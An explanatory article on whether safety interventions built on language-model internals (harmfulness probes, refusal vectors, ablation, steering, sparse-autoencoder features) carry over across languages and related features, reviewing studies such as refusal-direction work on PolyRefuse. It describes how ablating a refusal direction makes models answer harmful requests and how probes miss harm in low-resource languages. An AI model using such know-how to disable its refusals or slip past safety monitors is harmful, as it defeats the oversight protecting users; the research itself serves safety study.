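# Whether safety interventions on one internal feature carry over to analogous features in language models

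## What it means for an intervention to carry over

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one piece at a time, computing long lists of numbers called activations at each step. Some patterns in these numbers track things people care about, such as whether a request is harmful, whether a statement is true, or which character the model is playing. Researchers call such a pattern a feature. Safety researchers read features to monitor a model and alter them to change how it behaves. They usually find a feature from one kind of example, such as English prompts, one character trait, or one fact about one person. Then they, or whoever deploys the resulting tool, rely on it for other kinds of examples too.

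A safety team might build two tools for a chatbot from a few hundred English prompts, half of them harmful. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and flags requests that look harmful. The other is a refusal vector, a list of numbers that makes the model more likely to decline when the team adds it to the activations. Both work well on held-out English prompts, so the company turns them on for all users, including those who write in Thai, Yoruba or Tajik. In those languages, the probe may miss harmful requests, and the vector, at the strength the team chose, may no longer make the model refuse the right ones. That depends on how the model represents harm in languages the team never examined. The team could easily miss a failure, because all its tests are in English.

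### Directions and what researchers do with them

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in these experiments, the vector has 4,096 entries, so one can picture it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space. The dot product of a point and an arrow of length one measures how far the point lies along the arrow. It is calculated by multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results.

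Much of this research assumes that features are directions, so that a point further along the arrow has more of the feature. That is a hypothesis, and probably only roughly true, but it makes the tools very simple. The easiest way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. Run the model on harmful prompts and average the activations h at a chosen layer and token, do the same for harmless prompts, and take the difference in means:

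r = mean of h on harmful prompts − mean of h on harmless prompts

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) first applied this recipe to refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. The vector r has a direction, along which the two averages differ, and a length, which is the distance between them.

Steering means adding the vector while the model runs:

h′ = h + αr

The number α sets the strength. A positive α pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it; Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, gives the same formula for steering character traits. Ablation takes the direction out instead. With u standing for r rescaled to length one, the formula is

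h′ = h − (h · u)u

This step sets the component along u to zero for every prompt and leaves everything orthogonal to u unchanged. Researchers normally ablate at all layers and all tokens so that no later layer can write the direction back in.

A linear probe only reads. Its score is

score = w · h + b

where training on labelled examples has fixed the weights w and the offset b. The probe flags a prompt when the score is above zero, which is the same as saying that w · h exceeds a threshold of −b. As Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out, the probe registers only movement along w: a prompt can move any distance at right angles to w and keep the same score.

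Finally there is a measure of how alike two directions are, the cosine similarity:

cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

where |v| is the length of v. It is 1 for parallel arrows, 0 for arrows at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Papers on transfer report it constantly. It ignores how long the arrows are, though, and it ignores where in the space the prompts sit.

### The direction, the threshold, the strength and the use

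A feature family is a set of features that play the same role for different items, such as the features for "harmful request" in English, Thai and Yoruba. Members of a family are analogues of one another. Researchers build an intervention on one member, the source, and try it on another, the target. The intervention carries over if it works on the target as intended without being rebuilt or recalibrated. This strict condition combines four requirements that can fail separately.

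For an intervention to carry over from English to another language, harmful prompts in that language must differ from harmless ones along roughly the same direction as in English. The threshold must also match. A probe compares its reading with a fixed number, and that number will be wrong for Thai if every Thai prompt reads lower than its English translation. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts along the direction must be large enough too, because ordinary variation between prompts can hide a small gap even when the direction is right. Finally, later layers must use the direction in the same way, because a prompt's position along it affects behaviour only through what those layers compute from it. A model might represent harm in Thai well but have no later computation that turns this into a refusal.

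### An invented example in two dimensions

In a simplified example, the residual stream consists of two numbers, x and y, and the model refuses whenever x exceeds 2. The example uses three languages: English, B and C. The values below are averages, and real prompts would vary around them.

| | English | Language B | Language C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless average | (0, 0) | (−2, 5) | (0, −5) |
| Harmful average | (4, 0) | (0, 5) | (1, −3) |
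| Difference in means | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| Cosine with English | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Gap along x | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Refused with no intervention | harmful only | neither | neither |
| Refused after adding 3 to x | both | harmful only | both |
| Refused after setting x to 0 | neither | neither | neither |

In English, a probe that reads x separates harmful requests from harmless ones with a threshold of 2, halfway between the two groups' averages, and the model refuses the requests it should.

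B's direction is parallel to the English one (cosine 1), but the English probe misses B's harmful prompts, which sit at x = 0, and the model answers them. B's prompts all lie further left than the English ones, and the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is half as wide. A threshold of −1 would sort B's prompts correctly, so the team already has a usable direction and only needs to calibrate it for B.

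C has a different problem, because its harmful and harmless prompts differ mostly along y, which neither the English probe nor the refusal rule uses. The gap along x is 1, compared with 4 in English, so C keeps 25% of the English signal. The gap along x is also about 45% of C's own full gap of about 2.24, and this share is the cosine, 1/√5. Moving the threshold to 0.5 would separate the two averages, but the gap is so narrow that many individual prompts would probably land on the wrong side.

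The team then steers the model by adding 3 to x. In B, this raises the harmful average to 3 and the harmless average to 1, so the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. In English and C, the same change raises the harmless average to 3, so the model starts refusing harmless requests. No single strength works for all three languages, even though the steering direction and the model's rule for refusing are the same in each.

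Ablation works more consistently across languages. Setting x to zero stops the model from refusing anything in any of them, and would do so even in a language whose harmful and harmless prompts had identical values of x. A successful ablation therefore shows that refusals in different languages depend on a shared mechanism, but not that the model detects harm in the same way in each. The result is little help in predicting whether an alarm built for English will work in Yoruba.

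The result changes when C is the source. Ablating C's direction moves the English harmful average from (4, 0) to (3.2, −1.6), where x is still above 2, so the model still refuses. The intervention therefore switches off refusal when carried over from English to C, but not from C to English. The cosine between the two directions cannot by itself predict this difference, because it is 0.45 whichever language is the source.

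Ablating C's direction in C itself moves both of C's averages to the point (2, −1), at the very edge of refusal, so the harmless prompts end up closer to being refused than they were. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) raises this worry about real models, because ablation sets a reading to zero and zero may not be a sensible value for the activations. In one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, ablation led to nonsense output.

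### How the four come apart in real models

A study can detect a misplaced threshold only if its measure depends on where the threshold is. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) fits a probe for harmfulness on English activations alone and then uses it to score prompts in other languages. It reports AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. This is a clean test of whether the direction carries over, but it doesn't test the threshold, because AUROC depends only on how the prompts rank. In language B, for example, the harmful average scores above the harmless one, which gives a perfect AUROC, but it still falls below the threshold set on English, so the probe doesn't flag it.

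The opposite ambiguity affects studies that look at the probe's confidence. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) trains an English probe that outputs a probability of "unsafe", applies it to other languages, and takes reduced confidence as a sign that the model keeps a separate representation for each language. Separate representations are one possible cause, but a plain shift like B's would also lower the confidence while leaving the direction intact. Subtracting each language's own average before applying the probe would remove the shift and help distinguish the two causes.

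Rotation of a feature's direction can reduce a probe's performance less than one would guess. Tsatsos studied transfer between models instead of languages, applying probes from four base models unchanged to eight later models trained from them. The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. If rotation alone determined the result, the probes would have kept a share of the later model's separation equal to the cosine of that angle, which is 0.82 to 0.86 for the four models made by distillation (training on another model's outputs). On those four, the probes kept 0.88 to 0.98. Across all eight later models, the AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the main test set.

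The strength of the signal may vary across languages. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that refusal directions were nearly parallel across languages, but that the model often separated harmful from harmless prompts poorly outside English.

The best evidence on later use comes from work that separates detecting harm from refusing. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the first token, prompts clustered by whether they were harmful, even when the model went on to comply, while at the second they clustered by whether the model refused. Each token yields its own direction, and adding either direction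 makes the model refuse harmless requests.

Zhao and colleagues tested what each direction does by appending a question asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". A reader of the LessWrong post *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* asked whether "No" counted as a refusal here, and the reply was that the refusal direction seems to work rather shallowly, by bringing out refusal-like words. Since "No" is such a word, the model might have produced it whatever its internal representation of harm. The flip to "Certainly" has no such easy explanation, so it is stronger evidence than the "No" result.

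Other measurements also show that the two directions differ, by an amount that depends on the model and the layer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between them in GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI. *HARC* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B the cosine changes with depth and the directions diverge most in the late layers. An English refusal vector that works in Yoruba may therefore act on the mechanism that produces refusals, without relying on the model's detection of harm in Yoruba.

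Different directions can have similar effects. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) built eleven refusal directions from eleven kinds of request, including hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, and tasks beyond the model's abilities. The cosine similarity between these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. Adding any one of them to Gemma-2-9B at full strength made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones, up from 50% of each by design of the test set. The refusals differed mainly in wording, from moral objections to terse confusion.

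Removing any one of the eleven directions stopped at most about 14% of Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts, whereas removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds stopped 81%. On an older Qwen model, removing a single direction stopped anywhere from under 1% to over 73% of refusals, depending on the direction. The invented example has only one route to refusal, so ablation there either stops refusal completely or has no effect. Gemma seems to have several overlapping routes, and a vector can be strong enough to trigger refusal even if refusal doesn't depend on it alone.

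### What counts as a fair test

Suppose an ablation leaves the model answering 72% of harmful requests in some language. That sounds like a success for the ablation until one learns how many it answered before. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, met exactly this case in Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia: with no intervention the model already answered 88%. Ivanova therefore divides the change by the room that was left for it,

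Δ = (c_after − c_before) / (1 − c_before)

where c is the compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. A Δ of 1 means that ablation removed all remaining refusals, and 0 means no effect. For the Bashkir direction in Bashkir it is −1.30. The formula becomes jumpy when c_before is close to 1, since a few prompts then swing it a long way, but the raw figure would have been plainly misleading.

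A baseline alone is not enough, because a large enough push in any direction can disturb a model. A second comparison is therefore made with random directions, which can be generated in several ways. *SteerCheck* (2026) compares three kinds: directions drawn from the whole space, directions drawn from the few dimensions in which activations vary most, and directions built from the real data with scrambled labels, by randomly flipping the sign of each harmful-minus-harmless difference before averaging. The third kind keeps nearly everything about the real vector's construction except its meaning, so it should be the hardest to beat, but it can end up partly aligned with the real vector. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, controls for side effects by adding a direction that shifts the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real vector does. Across four models and seven behaviours,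 the real vectors clearly outperformed such controls. Raj also found that the cosine between two behaviours' directions only modestly predicted how much steering one would change the other.

A steering vector that outperforms random vectors may still not be specific to its target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) makes this point with vectors built from instructions to follow a particular ethical framework. Part of such a vector's effect comes from the presence of any instruction at all. Random vectors lack this generic effect, so comparing against them overstates how specific the vector is. A fairer comparison is with the vector for a competing framework, which shares the generic effect. For an English refusal vector, the comparison vector could be built from requests that are merely too vague to answer. The results of Joad and colleagues suggest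 that it would work about as well as the refusal vector.

Another baseline is a vector built on the target itself. If an English vector fails in Tajik, the two languages may differ, or no vector may work in Tajik, and only testing a Tajik vector on Tajik can distinguish these explanations. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) makes this comparison with a ratio called relative steerability, which is the effect of the source's vector on the target divided by the effect of the target's own vector. The paper excludes cases where steering hardly works to begin with, since the ratio is then mostly noise. Tsatsos likewise trains a new probe on each successor model and treats its performance as the ceiling for a transferred probe. In steering, however, a transferred vector can outperform the target's own. In the invented example, an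 English vector of the same length as C's own raises x about 2.2 times as far, because C's vector points mostly along y.

Averages also hide variation between inputs. Tan and colleagues examined individual inputs across 40 datasets and found that in several datasets the vector pushed almost half of the inputs the wrong way. Harmless prompts need as much attention as harmful ones, and they need to be difficult. The probes Tsatsos tested flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that merely sound alarming, drawn from a benchmark not used in training.

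The settings also have to stay fixed. Raj chooses the layer and strength on one set of data, freezes them, and then tests them on new data for the same behaviour. Among settings chosen to lower scores on standard ability benchmarks by no more than one percentage point, 37.5% still had their effect and stayed within that limit on the new data. With a three-point limit, 72.7% did. Choosing a new strength or threshold for each language is a useful test of whether the direction carries over, but a safety team that ships its English settings also relies on the strength and threshold carrying over.

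## Whether related concepts are arranged in parallel inside a model

The simplest way for English and Thai to share a harmless-to-harmful direction is for each language to have a fixed offset. Suppose the activation for concept c in language ℓ is

x(c, ℓ) = z(c) + u(ℓ)

where z(c) depends only on the meaning and u(ℓ) only on the language. Subtracting harmless from harmful in Thai cancels u(Thai) and leaves z(harmful) − z(harmless), and the same subtraction in English leaves exactly the same vector. The four points, harmless and harmful in two languages, form a parallelogram.

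A model has more than enough dimensions for this arrangement. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026) prove in *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* that the number of extra dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and that about 30 are enough for 7,000 languages. In their construction, the offsets have their own dimensions, so a probe that reads only the meaning dimensions would also keep its threshold in every language, unlike the English probe in the invented example. The proof shows that a parallel arrangement can exist, but it does not show whether training produces one.

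### The search for parallelograms

Before language models existed, psychologists modelled analogies such as "rat is to pig as goat is to what?" by placing the animals in a space and completing a parallelogram. In 2013 word2vec, a method that learns one vector per word from a large body of text, made the idea famous with king − man + woman ≈ queen. As *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026) recounts, Linzen objected in 2016 that the result often lies closest to one of the input words, so the test gives the expected answer only because it excludes the inputs. If the step from man to woman is short, king − man + woman stays near king whatever the step's direction, and queen may simply be king's nearest remaining neighbour, so passing the test is weak evidence that the step from king to queen is parallel to the step from man to woman.

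Sparse autoencoders gave researchers another place to look. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to break a model's activations into parts. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients f₁, f₂, and so on, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Training minimises the reconstruction error |x − x̂|² plus a penalty that grows with the number of non-zero coefficients. Researchers hope that each direction will then represent one concept, such as Paris, without anyone supplying a list of concepts. They also call these directions features, though a direction can help reconstruct activations without being one the model uses.

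Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, looked for parallelograms among such features in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. If the model has one direction for "country to capital", the step from Austria to Vienna should be similar to the step from Switzerland to Bern. The researchers computed the difference between every pair of feature directions and clustered the differences, but found mostly noise.

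To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's activations in an early layer, using word pairs whose relation they already knew. These pairs were also far from parallel. The differences varied most with word length. "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words, so the step from it to "Bern" includes a large change in length that has nothing to do with capitals. Some of the other distracting directions had no clear meaning. They removed these directions with linear discriminant analysis, which keeps the directions that vary a lot between relations and little within one. Afterwards, the clusters were much tighter and the four-sided figures were much closer to parallelograms.

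This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Linear discriminant analysis uses the relation labels to find directions on which pairs with the same label agree, so it would tighten the clusters somewhat in almost any data. The evidence consists of plots and a cluster-quality score from one model, with no accuracy reported for word pairs left out of the fitting. The improvement is also in the model's activations, so it doesn't change the outcome of the original search among autoencoder features.

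Later work strengthened the case for parallelograms but also narrowed it. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) filtered distractors out of Llama-2-7B's activations without fitting anything to the relations. They picked 80 attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that earlier work had found to copy a word's meaning instead of its spelling. Multiplying an activation by the combined weights of these heads keeps mostly the meaning. Sums such as Athens − Greece + China then had the right nearest neighbour (here Beijing) 80% of the time, against 47% for raw activations. The result also withstands Linzen's objection, because the input words stayed among the candidates, and many of the errors were in fact input words.

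The pattern doesn't hold for every relation. Changes of word form, as in coding − code + dance = dancing, worked better with heads that copy spelling. The arithmetic can't work for opposites, because the step from possible to impossible would have to equal the step from impossible to possible, and only the zero vector equals its own negative. Where the arithmetic did work, about 256 of the 4,096 dimensions were enough.

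Unlike a vector from a single word pair, a refusal vector averages over hundreds of prompts, so differences in length cancel out unless the harmful prompts are longer on average than the harmless ones.

### Families that form a curve

Some families of related concepts aren't parallel even after the distractors are removed. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace the difference to how often words occur together. Earlier work by Korchinski and others explained the parallel arrangement that lets vector addition solve analogies. It arises when word statistics depend on discrete attributes that are only weakly correlated. Time of year, however, is a continuous attribute. How often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, and Karkada and colleagues prove that word vectors learned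 from such statistics place the months around a closed loop. Large language models arrange the months in the same shape.

If the months are evenly spaced on a circle, the direction from one month to the next turns by 30° each time. The January-to-February direction has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with February-to-March, 0 with April-to-May, and −1 with July-to-August. A "one month later" vector built from the January-to-February step would therefore push July back towards June. Although all twelve months lie in one plane, no scaling of that vector would move every month towards the next.

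In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B by moving its activation from one weekday, month, letter or age to another, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through the whole family of values. Along the curve, the model's preferred answer passed through the intermediate values in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between values that aren't neighbours, and sometimes unrelated words became more probable than any value in the family. Distances along the curve also correlated more strongly with differences in the model's output than straight-line distances did (0.89 against 0.53 for months, and above 0.99 against 0.36 for ages).

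Sparse autoencoders have trouble representing curves because each feature is a single straight direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied how five types of autoencoder handle curved families of concepts in Llama-3.1-8B, including days, years, colours and temperatures. Ideally, a few features would span the whole curve and all fire at every point on it. At the other extreme, each feature would fire only on its own stretch of the curve. In practice, many features each covered a stretch, with overlaps and redundancy, an intermediate result that Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. Among the features for years, some fired once a decade, in response to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade.

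This suggests three ways in which an intervention on one such feature could fail. Removing the feature doesn't affect neighbouring values for which it is inactive. Where it is active, redundant features may carry the same information and keep the behaviour going. Adding more of the feature moves the activation in a straight line, which takes it off the curve instead of along it to the next value. Bhalla and colleagues offer this last point as an explanation for earlier failures of steering with single features, but they didn't test it directly because their own steering experiments moved along whole families.

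Comparing directions isn't a reliable way to find related features. For colours, days and temperatures, the cosine similarity between features didn't show which ones belonged to the same family, but statistics on which features fire together did. Different autoencoders also divided the same family into different features, although the family as a whole kept much the same shape. If a safety team found a feature for "harmful request in English", it could be just one part of a family that another autoencoder might have divided differently. None of these studies covered harmfulness across languages, so this possibility still needs to be checked.

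A single feature can have different effects in different prompts. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Across three autoencoders, 10,632 features that help the model link cities with countries fired often enough to analyse, but only 25 of them shifted the scores in a consistent direction. The removal always acts along the same line in the residual stream, so the variation comes from the later layers. These results show that a clear label on a feature does not guarantee a predictable effect, although tracking every word's score is a demanding test, since a safety team may care only whether the model refuses.

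### Two artificial languages for the same arithmetic

In a real model, two languages could become aligned through influences such as shared words, translated texts and sentences that mix them. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026), in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry*, excluded these influences by training small transformers on arithmetic. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and wrap around, so 112 + 1 = 0. Each model learns two "languages" that have separate tokens for every number and symbol, and no training example mixes them. The languages share only the body of the network, a single layer with a 128-dimensional residual stream. The models trained on 30% of all number pairs, and the analysis covers 20 models per condition that solved at least 98% of the remaining problems for every task in both languages.

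Riemenschneider and Frank looked at the activation at the equals sign, where the model has worked out its answer. For each language they averaged the activations for each of the 113 answers and subtracted the language's overall mean, which removes any fixed offset. They then took three measurements:

- **Subspace overlap** compares the eight directions along which one language's answers vary most with the corresponding eight in the other language. It is 1 if both sets span the same eight-dimensional space and about 0.21 for random ones.
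- **Matched cosine** compares the direction for an answer in one language with the direction for the same answer in the other.
- **Cross-readout** gives the model a problem in one language and reads the answer off with the other language's number tokens. Guessing would succeed 0.9% of the time.

After training on addition alone, the models used nearly the same eight dimensions for addition in both languages, with an overlap of 0.944. But the directions representing each number differed between the languages. The matched cosine was 0.015, and cross-readout succeeded 1.1% of the time. The task alone does not explain the overlap, since separately trained models overlapped by only 0.216. The models also relied on the shared space. Removing the subspace found in one language lowered accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points, while removing one taken from a separately trained model lowered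 it by 0.1 points.

Correct addition can't force them to agree. Suppose someone secretly renames the second language's numbers, replacing each input x with 2x + 1 and each answer x with 2x + 2. Then 3 + 4 = 7 becomes 7 + 9 = 16, which is still true. In general, inputs can change to kx + δ and answers to kx + 2δ, for any δ and any k except 0, because

(ka + δ) + (kb + δ) = k(a + b) + 2δ

With 112 choices of k and 113 of δ, there are 12,656 such relabelings (including the one that changes nothing), and together they can move every answer. A model that gives 7 in one language the same direction as 16 in the other can add just as well as one that matches 7 with 7. The trained models need not follow any of these relabelings exactly, but good performance alone doesn't determine which numbers share a direction across the two languages.

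The other four conditions change what the models have to learn. Learning addition twice, under two task names, provides more training but no new constraint. In subtraction, δ cancels, since (ka + δ) − (kb + δ) = k(a − b), so the answer 0 stays 0 while other answers can still change. Learning addition and subtraction together forces δ to be 0 but leaves k free, so again only 0 is fixed. The last condition combines addition with picking the larger of two numbers, which rules out every relabeling except the one that changes nothing, because no other keeps the numbers in order.

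| Training | Possible relabelings | Answers with a fixed identity | Subspace overlap | Matched cosine, all answers | Matched cosine, zero | Cross-readout, all answers | Cross-readout, zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 12,656 | none | 0.944 | 0.015 | 0.051 | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| Addition twice | 12,656 | none | 0.928 | 0.003 | −0.083 | 1.2% | 5.5% |
| Subtraction | 12,656 | zero | 0.889 | −0.008 | 0.907 | 1.8% | 77.5% |
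| Addition and subtraction | 112 | zero | 0.855 | 0.039 | 0.792 | 1.2% | 65.8% |
| Addition and larger-of-two | 1 | all | 0.924 | 0.843 | 0.875 | 12.5% | 27.3% |

The directions matched where, according to the argument, the tasks determine the answer's identity. Subtraction aligned zero and almost nothing else, and only the larger-of-two task aligned the numbers in general. A further test changed the architecture instead of the tasks, so that each language used the same parameters for a number as input and as output. Inputs and answers then had to follow the same relabeling, which again forces δ to be 0. With addition as the only task, cross-readout rose to 86% for zero but stayed near chance for the other answers.

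Alignment was still far from complete. On the larger-of-two task, the cosine reached 0.843, but cross-readout reached only 12.5%. Small errors in direction probably matter because cross-readout has to pick one number out of 113. It also doesn't subtract the language's mean, so a leftover offset could make it pick the wrong number. This condition was also the hardest to train. It took 72 runs to get 20 models above the 98% threshold, though most of the rejected runs fell only slightly short.

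Alignment also sometimes worked in only one direction. Of the 20 subtraction models, 11 mapped zero correctly in both directions and 9 in only one. In the direction that failed, the model usually mapped zero to the same wrong number.

### A shared subspace does not guarantee matching directions

Riemenschneider and Frank also ran a probe in Thai that closely matched the English one. They froze the models, trained a linear classifier in one language to detect whether the result was 0, and applied it unchanged to the other language. They did the same for the result 1. Half the test cases were positive, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

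| Training | Accuracy in the other language, result 0 | Accuracy in the other language, result 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 50% | 50% |
| Addition twice | 49% | 52% |
| Subtraction | 84% | 50% |
| Addition and subtraction | 86% | 51% |
| Addition and larger-of-two | 76% | 74% |

By contrast, removing the other language's whole subspace at the same place in the network lowered performance by 94 to 99 percentage points in all five conditions. An ablation can therefore carry over completely between two languages even when a probe for a particular answer does no better than chance. Both require the subspace to match, but the probe also requires the direction within it to match.

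Two features can occupy the same subspace without pointing in the same direction. If the subspace has one dimension, their directions must be either the same or opposite, but in two or more dimensions they can differ by any angle. A safety team that measures high overlap between English and Thai activations therefore still has to compare the harmful-minus-harmless directions in the two languages. Such comparisons have given different results for different interventions. Refusal directions are nearly parallel across languages, while the vectors from editing one fact in two languages are often nearly orthogonal.

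Real languages have shared words and translations that help a model align them, so they should usually align better than the languages in the addition-only models. Riemenschneider and Frank expect weaker alignment for rarely mentioned entities and for languages with little training text, where a model may see too few relations to identify each concept. Their experiment doesn't test that prediction, because its two artificial languages had equal amounts of data.

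## Refusal across widely used languages

Researchers have tested refusal across real languages more thoroughly than any other safety behaviour. The strongest positive result comes from Wang and colleagues, who took a refusal direction from prompts in one language and used it to control refusal in most of the thirteen others they tried. They began with two hypotheses. The first was that the English direction works in other languages, perhaps because models trained mainly on English text use English as a pivot. The second was that refusal is universal, so a direction from any language the model handles well should work about as well as the English one.

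### The PolyRefuse prompts

The PolyRefuse dataset contains English prompts and their Google Translate versions in Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Polish, Russian, Spanish, Thai and Yoruba. The harmful prompts come from three public collections of requests that a model should refuse, and the harmless ones come from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. Every language has the same 572 harmful test prompts, so a difference in refusal between German and Korean can't be due to one language having more harmful requests, though translation could still cause it.

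The models were small open ones from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi families. Wang and colleagues translated each reply back into English and passed it to WildGuard, an open classifier that labels replies as refusals or not. A reply counted as compliance if the model didn't refuse, even if it didn't do what was asked. In one case, Gemma accepted a Korean request for a campaign mocking overweight people but wrote one that encouraged them. Such replies were a fairly small share of the total.

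Before any intervention, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.9% of the harmful prompts in English and under 4% in German, Spanish, French, Italian, Dutch and Russian. It answered 25.0% in Japanese, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma-2-9B answered far fewer in English (0.4%) and Korean (7.9%), but it still answered 56.6% in Yoruba. Qwen2.5-7B answered slightly fewer in Spanish (8.7%) than in English (9.6%).

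Wide use alone doesn't make models refuse as reliably in a language as they do in English. Japanese and Korean both fall short, despite having many users and plenty of text. Wang and colleagues single out Yoruba as "safety-misaligned" and call the languages in which models refuse reliably "safety-aligned", but the second label doesn't always fit. They flag a language as vulnerable when compliance exceeds 10%, and Qwen exceeded that level in ten of the fourteen languages, including German, Chinese and Thai, which they then used as safety-aligned sources.

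### Removing the direction and adding it

Wang and colleagues first dropped any harmful prompt that the model wasn't inclined to refuse. For each source language, they then computed a difference in means between the remaining harmful prompts and the harmless ones. The resulting direction mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse, because it separates harmful requests that the model is about to refuse from harmless ones that it is about to answer.

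Ablation then tests whether refusal in the target language depends on the source language's direction. Removing the English direction raised compliance substantially in every language and every model. The test of universality removed German, Chinese and Thai directions in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and each brought compliance near or above 90% in all the safety-aligned languages. Japanese, Korean and Russian directions also carried over well. Llama refuses rather unreliably in Korean, but the language evidently still yielded a usable direction.

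Yoruba was more of an exception as a source of refusal directions than as a target. Removing the English direction raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%, about 70% of the possible increase. Directions taken from Yoruba mostly carried over poorly to other languages, though they did somewhat better in Gemma, the model that refuses most often in Yoruba. Llama's refusals to Yoruba prompts typically began with the English word "I", which suggests that the model often switched to English to refuse.

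Wang and colleagues checked for side effects in Llama using English prompts. Removing the refusal direction cut the refusal rate from 99% to 2% and lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.5 to 68.0. Removing each of two comparison vectors left refusal at 100% and 55% and lowered MMLU by at least 2.5 points. The paper calls these vectors random, but both were harmful-minus-harmless differences taken at other layers and tokens, which makes them a more demanding comparison than arbitrary directions. Still, the comparison covers only two vectors and one language.

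The opposite test added a direction from English, German or Thai. Compliance with harmful prompts dropped to near zero in most languages, and in Gemma it dropped to 0% in most languages. Adding the English direction to Gemma lowered compliance in Yoruba only from 58% to 28%.

These figures show that later layers turn the same intervention into refusal in many languages. They cover only harmful prompts, so they don't show whether a strength chosen in English would also make the model refuse ordinary Thai requests. Of the four things that must carry over, the two experiments give good evidence for the direction and its use by later layers, but very little for the threshold or the strength.

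### How a shared direction leaves room for unequal safety

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the refusal directions of different languages being roughly parallel. They compared each language's direction with the harmful-minus-harmless differences of the other languages at each layer. The cosine similarity was consistently high around the layer the direction came from. They show these similarities in heatmaps but give no table of values. Their two-dimensional plots also show parallel arrows, but they note that the arrows are illustrative, so the cosines are better evidence.

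If the directions are parallel, removing one removes them all. That leaves the question of why Llama answers fifteen times as many harmful requests in Korean as in English. Language B in the invented example combined the same two things: its direction matched the English one, but its harmful prompts fell short of the refusal threshold. To put rough numbers on such a shift, suppose that the readings of harmful prompts along the shared direction form a bell curve in each language, equally wide in all of them, and that the model refuses whenever a reading passes a fixed threshold. Then

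compliance = Φ((t − m) / s)

where t is the threshold, m is the average reading in that language, s is the standard deviation, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. Llama's 1.9% in English would put the average harmful prompt 2.1 standard deviations above the threshold. Its 29.2% in Korean would put the average only 0.5 above, and its 82.9% in Yoruba about 0.9 below. A slide of roughly one and a half standard deviations, along a direction that hasn't turned at all, is enough to produce the Korean gap.

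By the same arithmetic, compliance may have stayed high in Yoruba only because it started higher. In the bell-curve model, Gemma's drop from 58% to 28% in Yoruba corresponds to a push of about 0.8 standard deviations. An equal push would take Korean from 7.9% to 1.4%, and the other languages lower still, nearly eliminating compliance everywhere but Yoruba. Wang and colleagues instead take the Yoruba result as a sign that refusal is hard to induce in a language where safety alignment doesn't exist. The bell curves are an assumption, and Yoruba may well have further problems, but such problems aren't needed to explain this result.

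### Whether harmful prompts are harder to separate outside English

Wang and colleagues explain the gap differently. In their plots, harmful and harmless prompts form distinct groups in English but overlap in other languages, where the harmful prompts that the model answered lie between the two groups. On this account, the refusal signal in those languages points in the right direction but is too weak to be reliable.

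They measured this with the silhouette score. For a single prompt, let a be its average distance to the other prompts in its own group and b its average distance to the prompts in the other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

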